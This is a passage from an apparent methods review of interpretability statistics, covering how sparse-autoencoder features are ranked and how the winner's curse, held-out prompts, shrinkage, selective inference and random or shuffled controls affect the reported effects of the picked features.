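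The straight-line approximation also fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose either of two features is enough to bring the probability of "B" close to its maximum. Changing one slightly has almost no effect, so both get an attribution near zero, even though removing both would make the probability fall sharply. Adding up the individual attributions misses such interactions.

Averaging a feature's strength and slope separately before multiplying them can give its contribution the wrong sign. For example, a feature might have strength 10 on one of ten prompts, where the slope is 0.05, and strength 0 on the other nine, where the slope is −0.01. Its average strength is 1 and its average slope is −0.004, so multiplying the averages gives a contribution of −0.004. Multiplying within each prompt and then averaging gives the correct first-order figure, 0.05. This matters in practice because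 SAE features fire rarely. Guo and colleagues found that for 17 to 52% of the selected features, the part lost by multiplying averages was larger than the part kept.

### Measured effects

Measuring the change in output directly avoids assuming that the output responds linearly to the intervention. The result is the effect of the particular intervention, at the size and on the prompts tested. This rule usually takes too much compute to apply beyond a shortlist, so its results also reflect the artefacts of the rule that produced the shortlist. It also favours features with large activations, because ablating them makes a bigger edit. Dividing the effect by the size of the edit shows how much of a feature's rank comes from this advantage.

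Ablating features one at a time undervalues those that have a backup. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". He trained a small SAE on such sentences and found features that fired strongly when one particular name was the answer. These features contribute to the answer, but removing the 15 most selective ones together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

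Munigety also tested whether the most selective features had the largest effects. For each of the top ten features, he measured selectivity by dividing its average activation when its name was the answer by its average when the same name was the other person in the sentence. He then ablated the feature and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. The correlation between selectivity and the size of this fall was −0.56, so he concludes that ranking by selectivity may promote the wrong features.

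Ten features are too few to support this. With so few, a correlation of −0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.88 to 0.11, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no relation. The correlation is also negative only because of the three features with ratios of 80 or more. Among the other seven, whose ratios are below 20, it is +0.49. A ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. For example, the "Sid" feature's ratio of 321 implies an average activation of about 0.1 when Sid was not the answer.

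The measured effects are noisy. The "Sid" feature's ablation effect is 0.34 in the table behind the correlation but 0.85 in a later test on the same kind of prompt. Substituting the second value reduces the correlation to about −0.1. This shows that the result depends on one feature, but it is not a corrected estimate, because the other features' effects were also larger on average in the later test. Munigety's data still support the weaker claim that a very selective feature can have a small effect.

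### How stable the picked set is

A list of top features suggests that those features matter most. Researchers can check this by changing one choice to a reasonable alternative and repeating the selection.

Changing the model can change the list of top features even when the predictions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression trained on each of 24 tabular datasets, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among input variables such as age or occupation. When two models predicted the same outcome for the same case, at least one of their top three variables differed in 76.8% of comparisons. In predicting income, for instance, one tree-based model relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age.

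This measure is strict, since swapping the third and fourth variables counts as a disagreement. Only 8.0% of comparisons had no top variable in common. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the class of model, and a tree-based and a linear model did differ more often, in 87.6% of cases. But combining that figure with the overall rate gives a disagreement rate of about 70% between two tree-based models, so the class of model explains only part of the disagreement. Models can also disagree without either being wrong, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. The disagreement becomes a problem when a researcher studies one model and describes the result as the reason for the decision in general.

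The method used to extract a circuit can matter as much as the model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small language models to predict the next step of a mathematical proof. They then compared the attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) in the circuits of two versions of the model, one with 75% of its weights forced to zero. About eight of the top ten heads were the same in both, an overlap of 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1.

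However, many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them, which was the same for both versions. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A study of SAE features faces the same risk if it ranks them by a count, such as the number of prompts on which they fire, and compares the top of the list across two sets of prompts, but it can report its rule for ties in one sentence.

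The results also depend on the prompts. When Munigety used names that had not appeared in training, the strongest feature for each name was one of three he had not picked, rather than any of his ten. When he reworded the sentences, the original features still fired on their names, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A list drawn from one template may therefore correctly describe when features fire on other wordings but overstate their effects there.

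### Averages that hide opposite effects

Both attribution and measured effects are usually averaged over prompts. If ablating a feature lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.6 on half of the prompts and raises it by 0.4 on the other half, its average effect is −0.1. The feature then ranks below one whose ablation lowers the log-probability by 0.2 on every prompt, even though the first feature's effect, ignoring sign, averages 0.5.

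*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important for the name task Munigety used, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first in the sentence, as in "When Tom and Mary went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The second case is about steering a model on questions about gun rights. The average response rose smoothly with steering strength, but the steering worked in the wrong direction for a significant fraction of the questions. The note gives no figures, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

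Researchers can detect this from the effects they have already computed on each prompt. They can report the share of prompts with positive and negative effects, and the average absolute effect. The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. It also warns against trying many ways of dividing the prompts until one explains the variance, because that would be a new round of selection.

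### Which rule suits which claim

The best rule depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the features. If the claim is that a feature signals when something is present in the text, the right score is the difference in the feature's activation between texts with and without that thing, and its effect on the output does not matter. The two sets of texts should be as similar as possible in every other way. Munigety's ten features perfectly separated prompts in which their name was the answer from prompts without that name, even after the rewording that halved their ablation effects. A monitor needs only that ability, though a harder test would include prompts in which the name appears but is not the answer.

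Probe weights and correlations suit claims about prediction, such as the claim that a feature's activation helps predict whether the model will answer correctly. They are also useful for finding candidate features when the outcome is outside the model and there is no gradient to compute.

To support a claim that removing or boosting a feature changes the output, the researcher should rank features by attribution, then measure the effect of changing the top ones by the amount they intend to use. Ranking takes two forward or backward runs per prompt, and measuring takes one run per prompt for each shortlisted feature. With 100 shortlisted features and 71 prompts, measuring takes 7,100 runs, compared with 1.2 million for testing every feature. If the output may have levelled off, the shortlist should include some features with low attribution, because the gradient will be small for any that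 act as backups for each other.

Showing that a set of features is necessary for a behaviour requires ablating the whole set at once, because the effects of individual features do not reliably add up to the effect of the set. Measuring how much of a decision people can understand requires a score for every feature in the dictionary, because coverage is a share of the total score. Of the four scores, only attribution both estimates effects on the output and takes little enough compute to score every feature in a large dictionary.

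## Measuring effect sizes after the features have been picked

After ranking the features, a researcher usually wants to report how strongly the top ones affect the output. Reusing the scores that produced the ranking tends to overstate these effects because of the winner's curse.

### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists encountered this problem with brain scans, which measure activity in about 100,000 small volumes called voxels. They often pick the voxels that respond to a task to study in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warn against "double dipping", or using the same data both to pick the voxels and to measure the result.

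In one demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

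The researchers got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. They had kept voxels that happened to show the same pattern in both halves of the data, so the halves were no longer independent. When they picked voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy at decoding the kind of judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy at decoding the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant, so the circular analysis had made a false finding look as good as a true one. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by using all the prompts to pick features and then splitting those prompts to train and test a probe.

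A strict selection threshold doesn't prevent the problem. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They picked voxels that were more active in A than in D, with a correction for multiple testing. They then compared A with B in the same data and found a false significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations. A valid test would find one in about five.

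They also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that at least 42% contained a circular analysis. They don't conclude that these papers were wrong, because the circular analysis may not have mattered to the main claim or may have distorted the result only slightly.

Reusing data does no harm if, when there is no real effect, the reported quantity is statistically independent of the selection criterion. A researcher who picks features by how often they fire on web text can safely measure ablation effects on all the capital-city prompts. Independence is harder to establish when both steps use the same prompts. Suppose a researcher picks the feature with the largest combined effect on questions about capitals and questions about languages, then asks which kind of question it affects more. The sum and the difference of two effects look unrelated,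 but their covariance is

Cov(A + B, A − B) = Var(A) − Var(B)

where A and B are the measured average effects on the two kinds of question. If the effect on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 80 prompts about capitals and 20 about languages, the covariance is 1/80 − 1/20 = −0.0375. The sum has a variance of 0.0625, so on average the difference is −0.6 times the sum. Among 10,000 features with no effect at all, the largest sum will be about 0.96. The winning feature will therefore seem to affect language questions more by about 0.58. With 50 prompts of each kind, this bias disappears.

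### The winner's curse

A simple model gives the size of the overestimate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply a version of it to language models that rewrite their own instructions, and it works equally well for features. Write each measured effect as

measured effect = true effect + noise

Suppose the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e, which is the standard error of one feature's measurement. The measured effects then have standard deviation √(s² + e²). With n features, the largest measured effect is on average κ√(s² + e²), where κ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10,000 features, κ is about 3.85.

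The reliability R = s² / (s² + e²) is the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between features. In this model, the expected true effect of a feature is R times its measured effect. The measurement of the top feature is therefore too high by

overestimate = (1 − R) · κ · √(s² + e²)

In the following table, a feature's effect on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error is 0.1 with 100 prompts and 0.02 with 2,500.

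| Prompts | Spread of true effects (s) | Measured effect of the top feature | Its true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.385 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

With 100 prompts, half of the reported effect is noise. The smaller study also reports the larger effect (0.54 against 0.39), although the feature it picked is weaker. Averaging over more features doesn't help, because the model shrinks every measured effect by the same proportion. The top 100 features would have an average measured effect of 0.38 and an average true effect of 0.19.

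The problem is serious when the standard error, e, is at least as large as the spread of true effects, s. A researcher can estimate s² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured effects. To keep the overestimate below 5% of the reported figure, e² must be less than a nineteenth of s², which in this example takes about 1,900 prompts. If the ranking uses attribution and a template can generate the prompts, the researcher can use more of them. Adding prompts takes a lot of compute if the ranking uses measured effects, and a lot of labor if someone has to write each prompt by hand.

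The model assumes independent noise and normally distributed effects. Features that fire together share some of their noise, which reduces the effective number of competing features and lowers κ. The winner's curse also nearly vanishes if one feature is far stronger than the rest. For example, a feature with a true effect of 1 among 9,999 features with no effect would rank first almost every time, so its measured effect would be right on average.

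Hu and Tang measured the inflation directly. A language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. In a pre-registered study, the final score on the reused questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the reused set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Four candidates are far fewer than the thousands of features in a dictionary, but each loop reused the same questions every round, which lets the inflation build up. A study that ranks features only once would not have this second source of inflation.

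### Splitting the prompts

The most direct remedy is to measure the picked features on new prompts. If the study also has to tune something, such as a steering multiple, it needs a third set of prompts for the tuning.

1. Rank the features on the first set and fix the list.
2. Make every remaining choice on the second set, including the steering multiple, any cut-offs and the exact outcome to report.
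3. Measure the effects once on the third set and report them, whatever they are.

The researcher can explore the first two sets freely, but after seeing results from the third, cannot go back to the first two and then reuse the third. Guo and colleagues used two sets, one for choosing the candidate features and one for computing every gradient and ablation.

Splitting assumes that both sets are independent samples of the prompts the claim covers. It also makes both the ranking and the final measurement less precise. If a researcher splits 100 prompts evenly between the two steps, the top-ranked feature's true effect in the example falls from 0.27 to 0.22 on average, because a noisier ranking is more likely to put a weaker feature first. The standard error of the final measurement rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

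Errors in the selection and measurement halves are not independent if near-duplicate prompts are split between them. The capital-city task has two prompts for each country, with different wrong answers. Suppose 80% of the variance in a feature's effect comes from the country and 20% from the wrong answers, and the researcher puts one prompt for each country in each half. The errors in the two halves then have a correlation of 0.8, and the held-out measurement still contains 80% of the overestimate. Putting all prompts about a country in the same half avoids this. Brain researchers similarly assign whole scanning runs to one half or the other, because measurements within a run depend on each other. If the claim covers only these countries, their peculiarities are part of the effect, and only the noise from the wrong answers needs to be independent.

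Cross-fitting makes better use of a small set of prompts. The researcher divides them into, say, five parts, picks features using four of them and measures those features on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test, then average the results. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to start afresh in each round. This rules out filtering features by eye unless a different person does it each time, because the same person would remember which features looked good in earlier rounds.

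Cross-fitting requires selecting features five times instead of once. The rounds may pick different features, and the average then measures how well the selection rule works rather than the effect of any particular list. The average will tend to be slightly too low for the list picked on all the prompts, because each round ranked the features on only 80% of the prompts.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects the estimates without setting any prompts aside. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe the usual form in a comparison of ways to correct the winner's curse in experiments:

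shrunk effect = R · measured effect + (1 − R) · average effect

R is the reliability defined above, which the researcher estimates from the measured effects and their standard errors. In the example with 100 prompts, R is 0.5 and the average effect is zero, so the top feature's effect shrinks from 0.54 to 0.27, its expected true value. Hu and Tang tested such a correction on their rewritten instructions, estimating reliability from each loop's own data. With 16 questions, the winning versions' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the held-out figure afterwards. Reliability estimates from single runs were much less dependable, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.21.

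The formula relies on the true effects being roughly normally distributed, and features can easily violate this. If 1% of 10,000 features have a true effect of 1 and the rest have none, the spread of true effects is again about 0.1, so R is again about 0.5. The top feature will measure about 1.25, and shrinkage will reduce this to 0.63, increasing the error from 0.25 to 0.37. Researchers should therefore plot the measured effects before shrinking them, to check whether a few features stand apart from the rest.

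Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this by giving each estimate its own shrinkage factor. The corrected effect becomes

(σ² · m₀ + λτ · measured effect) / (σ² + λτ)

where σ is the standard error, m₀ the expected effect before seeing the data, τ the overall variance of true effects and λ the factor for that particular estimate. A large λ leaves the measured effect almost unchanged. They tested the method on 167 online experiments that had been run twice. Compared with uncorrected estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the mean absolute error by 12%, and the new method reduced it by 21%. They give no uncertainty for these figures. The uncorrected 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so these experiments were probably a mild test of selection bias.

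They also prove that shrinkage needs no further correction for selection if the assumed distribution of true effects is right and the selection acts on draws from that distribution. Ranking a dictionary once and reporting the top features meets the second condition. Shrinkage would leave a bias if someone tested a single feature on twenty sets of prompts and reported only the sets on which it passed, because that selection does not act on draws from the distribution.

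### Selective inference

A researcher can also account for the selection when calculating the confidence interval, using a method called selective inference. The top feature's measured effect had to exceed the runner-up's, so selective inference replaces the normal distribution of the measured effect with one that is cut off below the runner-up's measured effect. The confidence interval then contains all the true effects that are compatible with the measurement under this truncated distribution.

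Suppose the top feature measures 0.54 with a standard error of 0.1, so its ordinary 95% interval is 0.34 to 0.74. If the runner-up measures 0.24, allowing for selection barely changes the interval. If the runner-up measures 0.53, the interval that allows for selection runs from about −3.2 to 0.64. It extends so low because a feature that only just won could have a much lower true effect. If it did, most winning values under the truncated distribution would lie just above 0.53, as the observed 0.54 does. Berman and colleagues note that near ties can make the interval infinitely long. A hybrid method limits its length, but in their simulations the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary.

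Selective inference uses every prompt for both steps, but it gives these wide intervals. It also needs a selection rule that the researcher can write as a mathematical condition, such as "the largest of 10,000 attributions", so it can't handle a choice made by eye, such as "the clearest-looking of the top 50". With thousands of features, close runners-up are common, so fresh prompts are usually better if the researcher can get them.

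### When to leave the estimate alone

Every correction has a drawback, and sometimes it outweighs the benefit. If one feature has a true effect of 1 and the others have none, measuring it with 100 prompts gives an estimate with no appreciable bias and a standard error of 0.10. Splitting the prompts raises the standard error to 0.14 without removing any bias. In the example where the true effects have a spread of 0.1, the uncorrected estimate is too high by 0.27 on average, so removing that bias is worth the same increase in standard error.

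Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated experiments that compared two treatments on 20 to 100 people. When the treatments were equally good or slightly different, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's own effect. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best. No method did best on every measure. A correction can also add so much variance that the researcher can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing default.

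The right choice also depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the example with 100 prompts, the top feature has a measured effect of 0.54 and a true effect of 0.27, while the strongest feature in the dictionary has a true effect of 0.385. The measurement overstates the picked feature's true effect by 0.27 and the strongest feature's by 0.16. The difference, 0.11, is how much effect the researcher loses by picking the wrong feature. Someone who needs to choose a feature for steering, but not to report its effect, should use all the prompts for the ranking, since holding some back makes that loss larger.

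Even an unbiased held-out estimate can be imprecise. When Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Inflation that held-out prompts do not remove

Measuring effects again on fresh prompts corrects overestimates that came from luck. It does not help if the procedure searches for the conditions under which a feature has the largest effect, because the effect under those conditions will be just as large on fresh prompts.

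One such choice is the token at which the researcher ablates the feature. A feature may be active at a hundred tokens in a collection of texts, and researchers usually measure its effect at the one where it fires most strongly. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs from the same starting point so that each feature meant the same thing in all of them. One training choice was changed in each. For Gemma-2-2B, only 13.9% of features fired most strongly at the same token in two of these SAEs, compared with 3.5% by chance. With a quarter as much text, the figure was 18.1%, so adding text reduced agreement.

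As a result, part of the apparent difference between SAEs in a feature's effect came from measuring it at different tokens. This difference accounted for 7.6% of the variance under the usual practice and was indistinguishable from zero when Noël used the same tokens for every SAE. In a second model, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. The experiment compared SAEs and didn't measure how far the strongest token overstates a feature's typical effect. To estimate that, a researcher can also measure the effect at a random sample of the tokens where the feature is active.

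Training a direction to have a large effect causes a more serious form of this inflation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied it in activation patching, where researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another. For example, a model reads a positive film review and is about to call the film "great". The researchers replace part of its state with the corresponding part from a negative review and measure how far the answer moves towards "terrible". In distributed alignment search (DAS), they train a direction and copy only the part of the state that lies along it. With the usual training objective, cross-entropy, the direction scores better the more probable it makes the new answer.

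These learned directions often moved the answer further than copying the entire state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested them on 90 tasks and 14 models at the last state before the output, where copying the entire state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In 1,096 of the 1,124 task-model combinations where some single direction could exceed the full copy, the learned direction did so. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the full copy, depending on the model.

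### How a part can exceed the whole

A part of the state can have a larger effect than the whole because the rest of the state may push the output back. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two dimensions. Switching inputs changes the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the output's slope is w = (1, 1), meaning that it rises by 1 for each unit in either dimension. Copying the whole state therefore changes the output by w · Δ = 1. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

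(d · w)(d · Δ)

For the direction halfway between Δ and w, which is about (0.92, 0.38), the effect is 1.207. For the perpendicular direction it is −0.207, so the two add up to 1. The first effect exceeds the total because copying along that direction also moves the state by 0.354 in the second dimension, which switching inputs does not change. Copying the rest of the state would undo that movement. The larger effect therefore does not show that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly. In this example the concept lies exactly along the first dimension, and copying that part alone gives an effect of 1.

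The proof that such effects add up assumes that the changes are small and the parts are perpendicular, but SAE features generally aren't perpendicular. Picking features by attribution can also produce a similar excess without any training. Suppose ten features each have an attribution of +0.3 and ten others each have −0.2, for a total of 1. A researcher who picks the first ten could report that they account for three times the total. Measuring on more prompts would give the same figure, because the excess doesn't come from noise. Reporting the negative attributions as well would show what the picked features leave out.

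Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much of the excess came from the training objective by changing only the objective. Starting from the same initial directions, they trained DAS to match the effect of the full copy instead of making the new answer as probable as possible. The learned effects then differed from the full copy's effect by a median of 3.0%. This is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess at that point in the model.

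Testing on held-out data did not remove the excess over the full copy. On the test prompts of one benchmark, directions trained with cross-entropy still exceeded the full copy in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could do so. When the test inputs were constructed differently from the training inputs, the excess often disappeared, but in those cases often no direction could exceed the full copy any longer.

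The full copy may be too low a standard, because it may carry a second feature that works against the concept and that the learned direction correctly omits. For instance, some of the tasks changed a sentence's subject from "senators" to "minister", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated these tasks with pairs that differed only in number, and the learned direction still exceeded the full copy in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the change of noun, the most obvious second feature, but the pairs cannot separate number from other properties of plural forms.

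### Comparing a learned effect with the full copy

The learned direction also has a larger effect than the full copy inside the network, where the full copy's effect is harder to interpret because the model can carry the same information through other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two effects at 18,221 locations in six small models, each a combination of a layer and a part of the sentence. The learned direction's effect was significantly larger at 16,489 of them. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input still left its effect too large at most locations, because each location normally carries only part of the whole input's effect. Training it to match the full copy's effect at the same location brought the two effects close together.

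They recommend a check that needs at most five patched runs of the model per test pair.

1. Copy the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. Use whichever gave the larger effect on the training pairs as the reference, and report it with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective chose.
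3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

They also repeat the learned intervention while holding the model's attention fixed, to test whether the effect comes from changing which tokens the model attends to. In their film-review example, a direction learned at the word "cherished" had an effect of 0.86, compared with 0.10 for the reference, where 1 is the effect of switching the whole review. With attention held fixed, the learned direction's effect fell by 89%. A researcher who reported only the 0.86 would have implied that this word carries most of the information about sentiment at that layer.

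The check can miss effects that the model produces through three or more parts of the sentence together, because the reference includes at most one other part. The check also measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot establish whether the direction stands for the right concept.

Researchers disagree about what an effect beyond the full copy means. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues called some of these effects illusions. In the case they describe, a learned direction combines two parts of the state: one that changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but doesn't change with the input. Copying along this direction activates a pathway that is normally dormant on those inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that such a case could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". On their view, the model does contain the pathway,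 and the intervention reveals it.

Both sides can accept the measurements, because the output does move further. They disagree about whether an explanation should include what the model could do under intervention. If a researcher claims that the model used a feature to answer these questions, the full copy is the right standard, and any excess over it is irrelevant. A researcher who wants to know whether someone could steer the model through that pathway has good reason to report the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only copying between inputs. Steering and ablation still lack a comparable reference, so a researcher who tunes a steering multiple for the largest effect should describe the result as what the feature can make the model do.

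## Testing the picked features against controls

Ablation and steering have no ready-made reference like the full copy, so it is hard to tell whether an effect of 0.3 or an interpretability rate of 80% is impressive. Researchers can create a reference by repeating the measurement on a control that should lack what they claim to have found.

### Three controls

| Control | What changes | Question it answers |
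|---|---|---|
| Matched random features | A random draw replaces the selection rule | Do the picked features differ from similar ones that the rule passed over? |
| Randomised network | Random numbers replace the trained weights | Would the same procedure find such features in a network that has learned nothing? |
| Shuffled labels | Labels move at random between prompts | Would the rule find features this good if none of them tracked the label? |

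To build a matched control, the researcher starts by listing, for each picked feature, the unpicked features in the same layer that fire about as often and whose ablation changes the activations by about the same amount. The researcher draws one feature at random from each list, which gives a control set as large as the picked set, and then measures both sets on prompts not used in the selection. Matching addresses the objection that the picked features have larger effects only because they are more active. But if the researcher also matches on attribution, the two sets will hardly differ, because the features were picked for their attribution.

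For a randomised network, the researcher resets the weights, trains a new SAE on the resulting activations, and repeats the selection, labelling and scoring exactly as before. Training the SAEs takes the most compute. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, so 20 randomised networks would take about 240 GPU-hours. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists versions that need less compute, such as reinitialising one block of layers or rotating a layer's activations at random. These are narrower tests, so a researcher should report which version they used.

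Shuffling suits selection rules that use labels, such as ranking features by how differently they fire when the model answers correctly and incorrectly. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, picks the top features again from scratch, and records how well they separate the shuffled groups. Picking again after each shuffle is essential because it includes the winner's curse in the control. If several prompts come from the same question, the researcher should move their labels together.

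### A p-value from control sets

Repeating a control many times gives a p-value. If b of B control sets do at least as well as the picked set, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

Suppose ablating 20 picked features lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.30 on average, and 2 of 99 matched sets lower it by at least as much. Then p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. The added 1s count the picked set as one of 100 sets, any of which could have ranked first under the null hypothesis. Without them, a researcher could get a p-value of zero from a few draws. *The Dead Salmons* notes that the test is valid for any number of draws, but that number limits how small the p-value can be. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100.

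If the researcher compares the picked set with randomly drawn sets on the same prompts used to rank the features, the p-value is too small because the winner's curse inflates only the picked set's measured effect.

### A blind rating of picked and random features

A claim about interpretability needs a rating in which nobody knows which features the rule picked. Suppose a researcher draws 50 of the picked features and 50 features from the whole dictionary, presents them in random order on identical pages, and asks raters whether each has a clear description. The raters call 40 of the picked features interpretable (80%) and 26 of the random ones (52%). The gap is 28 percentage points, and its standard error is

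√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 50) ≈ 0.09

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 10 to 46 points. This is good evidence that the picked features are clearer, but the size of the difference is still very uncertain. Estimating it to within 10 points either way would take about 160 features of each kind.

The gap measures the population mismatch but does not remove it. A claim about the dictionary still has to use the 52%, which has an interval of about 38 to 66%.

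For this purpose, the random features should not be matched to the picked ones. Suppose that matching on layer and frequency cut the gap from 28 points to 10. Layer and frequency would then account for about 18 points, but a reader who took 80% as typical of the dictionary would still be wrong by 28. Marks and colleagues' comparison of circuit features with a uniform random sample likewise measures the whole mismatch without identifying its cause.

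The researcher can check the blinding by asking raters to guess which features the rule picked. Raters will probably be right more than half the time even if the blinding worked, because a rater who guesses that every clear feature was picked will be right about 64 of the 100. Only a higher rate suggests that something on the page revealed which features were picked.

### Random controls in a study of wrong answers

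In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, then tested whether those features influence the answer. They studied two small Gemma 3 models on eight datasets. They used about 60% of the questions to find features, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. Each question appeared in three formats and several answer orders.

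A feature might predict errors only because it tracks something superficial. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore gave each feature four scores, for how much its activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the format of the prompt, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording of the text. They turned each score into a percentile among the features tested and dropped any feature with a percentile above 0.80 on any score. This filter and other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets, left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. They kept the 300 that best predicted the model's behaviour, then chose 55 whose directions seemed likely to affect its choice of letter.

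These filters are strict partly because of how they are built. If the four percentiles were unrelated, 59% of features would exceed 0.80 on at least one, no matter how weakly they tracked format. Nourbakhsh and colleagues warn that the score is relative and not a probability of contamination.

They then edited one feature at a time on the test questions by removing it, setting it to its average or boosting it. They measured how far this moved the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its highest score for a wrong letter. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly drawn features that were active on the test questions.

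| Position of the edit | Average change in margin, picked | Average change in margin, random |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Final token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

These averages ignore the direction of the change. The picked features moved the margin 0.041 more than the controls did at the question and option positions (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067), but 0.083 less at the final token (0.047 to 0.118). A study could have reported either result if it had tested only the question and option positions or only the final token.

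The filters may explain the reversal. At the final token the model is about to produce a letter, so features that track letters probably have the most influence there, and the filters remove many of them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested features picked by a rival method, HalluSAE. These features moved the margin by 1.760 at the final token, and 95.5% of the features HalluSAE relied on failed the filter wherever it selected them. However, HalluSAE's features typically fired on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the picked and random features, and this difference could account for much of their influence. The result for the picked features at the final token rests on only 20 distinct features.

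The interval understates the uncertainty about the advantage at the question and option positions, because the researchers did not closely match the random features to the picked ones on activation frequency or edit size. When they adjusted for these and other differences in a regression, the advantage fell to 0.021, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.048. The picked features typically had smaller edits than the random ones, so edit size alone probably doesn't explain the drop. At the option positions alone, the adjusted advantage was 0.049, still clearly above zero.

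Of 41,280 edits to picked features at the question and option positions, only 102 changed the answer: 35 corrected a wrong answer, 36 made a right answer wrong, and 31 replaced one wrong answer with another. Edits to picked features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, because the researchers made five different edits to each combination. The picked features therefore influence the model's preferences somewhat, but there is little evidence that they cause the errors they predict.

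Random features were also nearly as good at prediction. A classifier using 100 features picked by HalluSAE separated wrong from right answers with a score of 0.775, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using 100 random active features scored 0.761, so the 0.775 alone is not strong evidence for the selection method.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of voxels tested, found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system that contains no relevant mechanism. Its minimal example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a film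 review was positive, at p < 0.05.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. Estimation error, such as the winner's curse, comes from limited data or uncorrected tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, perhaps because the behaviour depends on something the SAE leaves out. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when either of two features could produce the answer by itself. Finally, the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim, for instance if they report that a model uses a feature when they have shown only that the feature predicts the model's answers.

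Controls address only some of these failures. Shuffled labels reveal estimation error, and a randomised network can show that a measurement doesn't support the claim. A set of features can pass both tests and still be one of several equally good explanations, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. For this, it recommends more targeted interventions, such as disabling each of the two features separately. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses without testing them.

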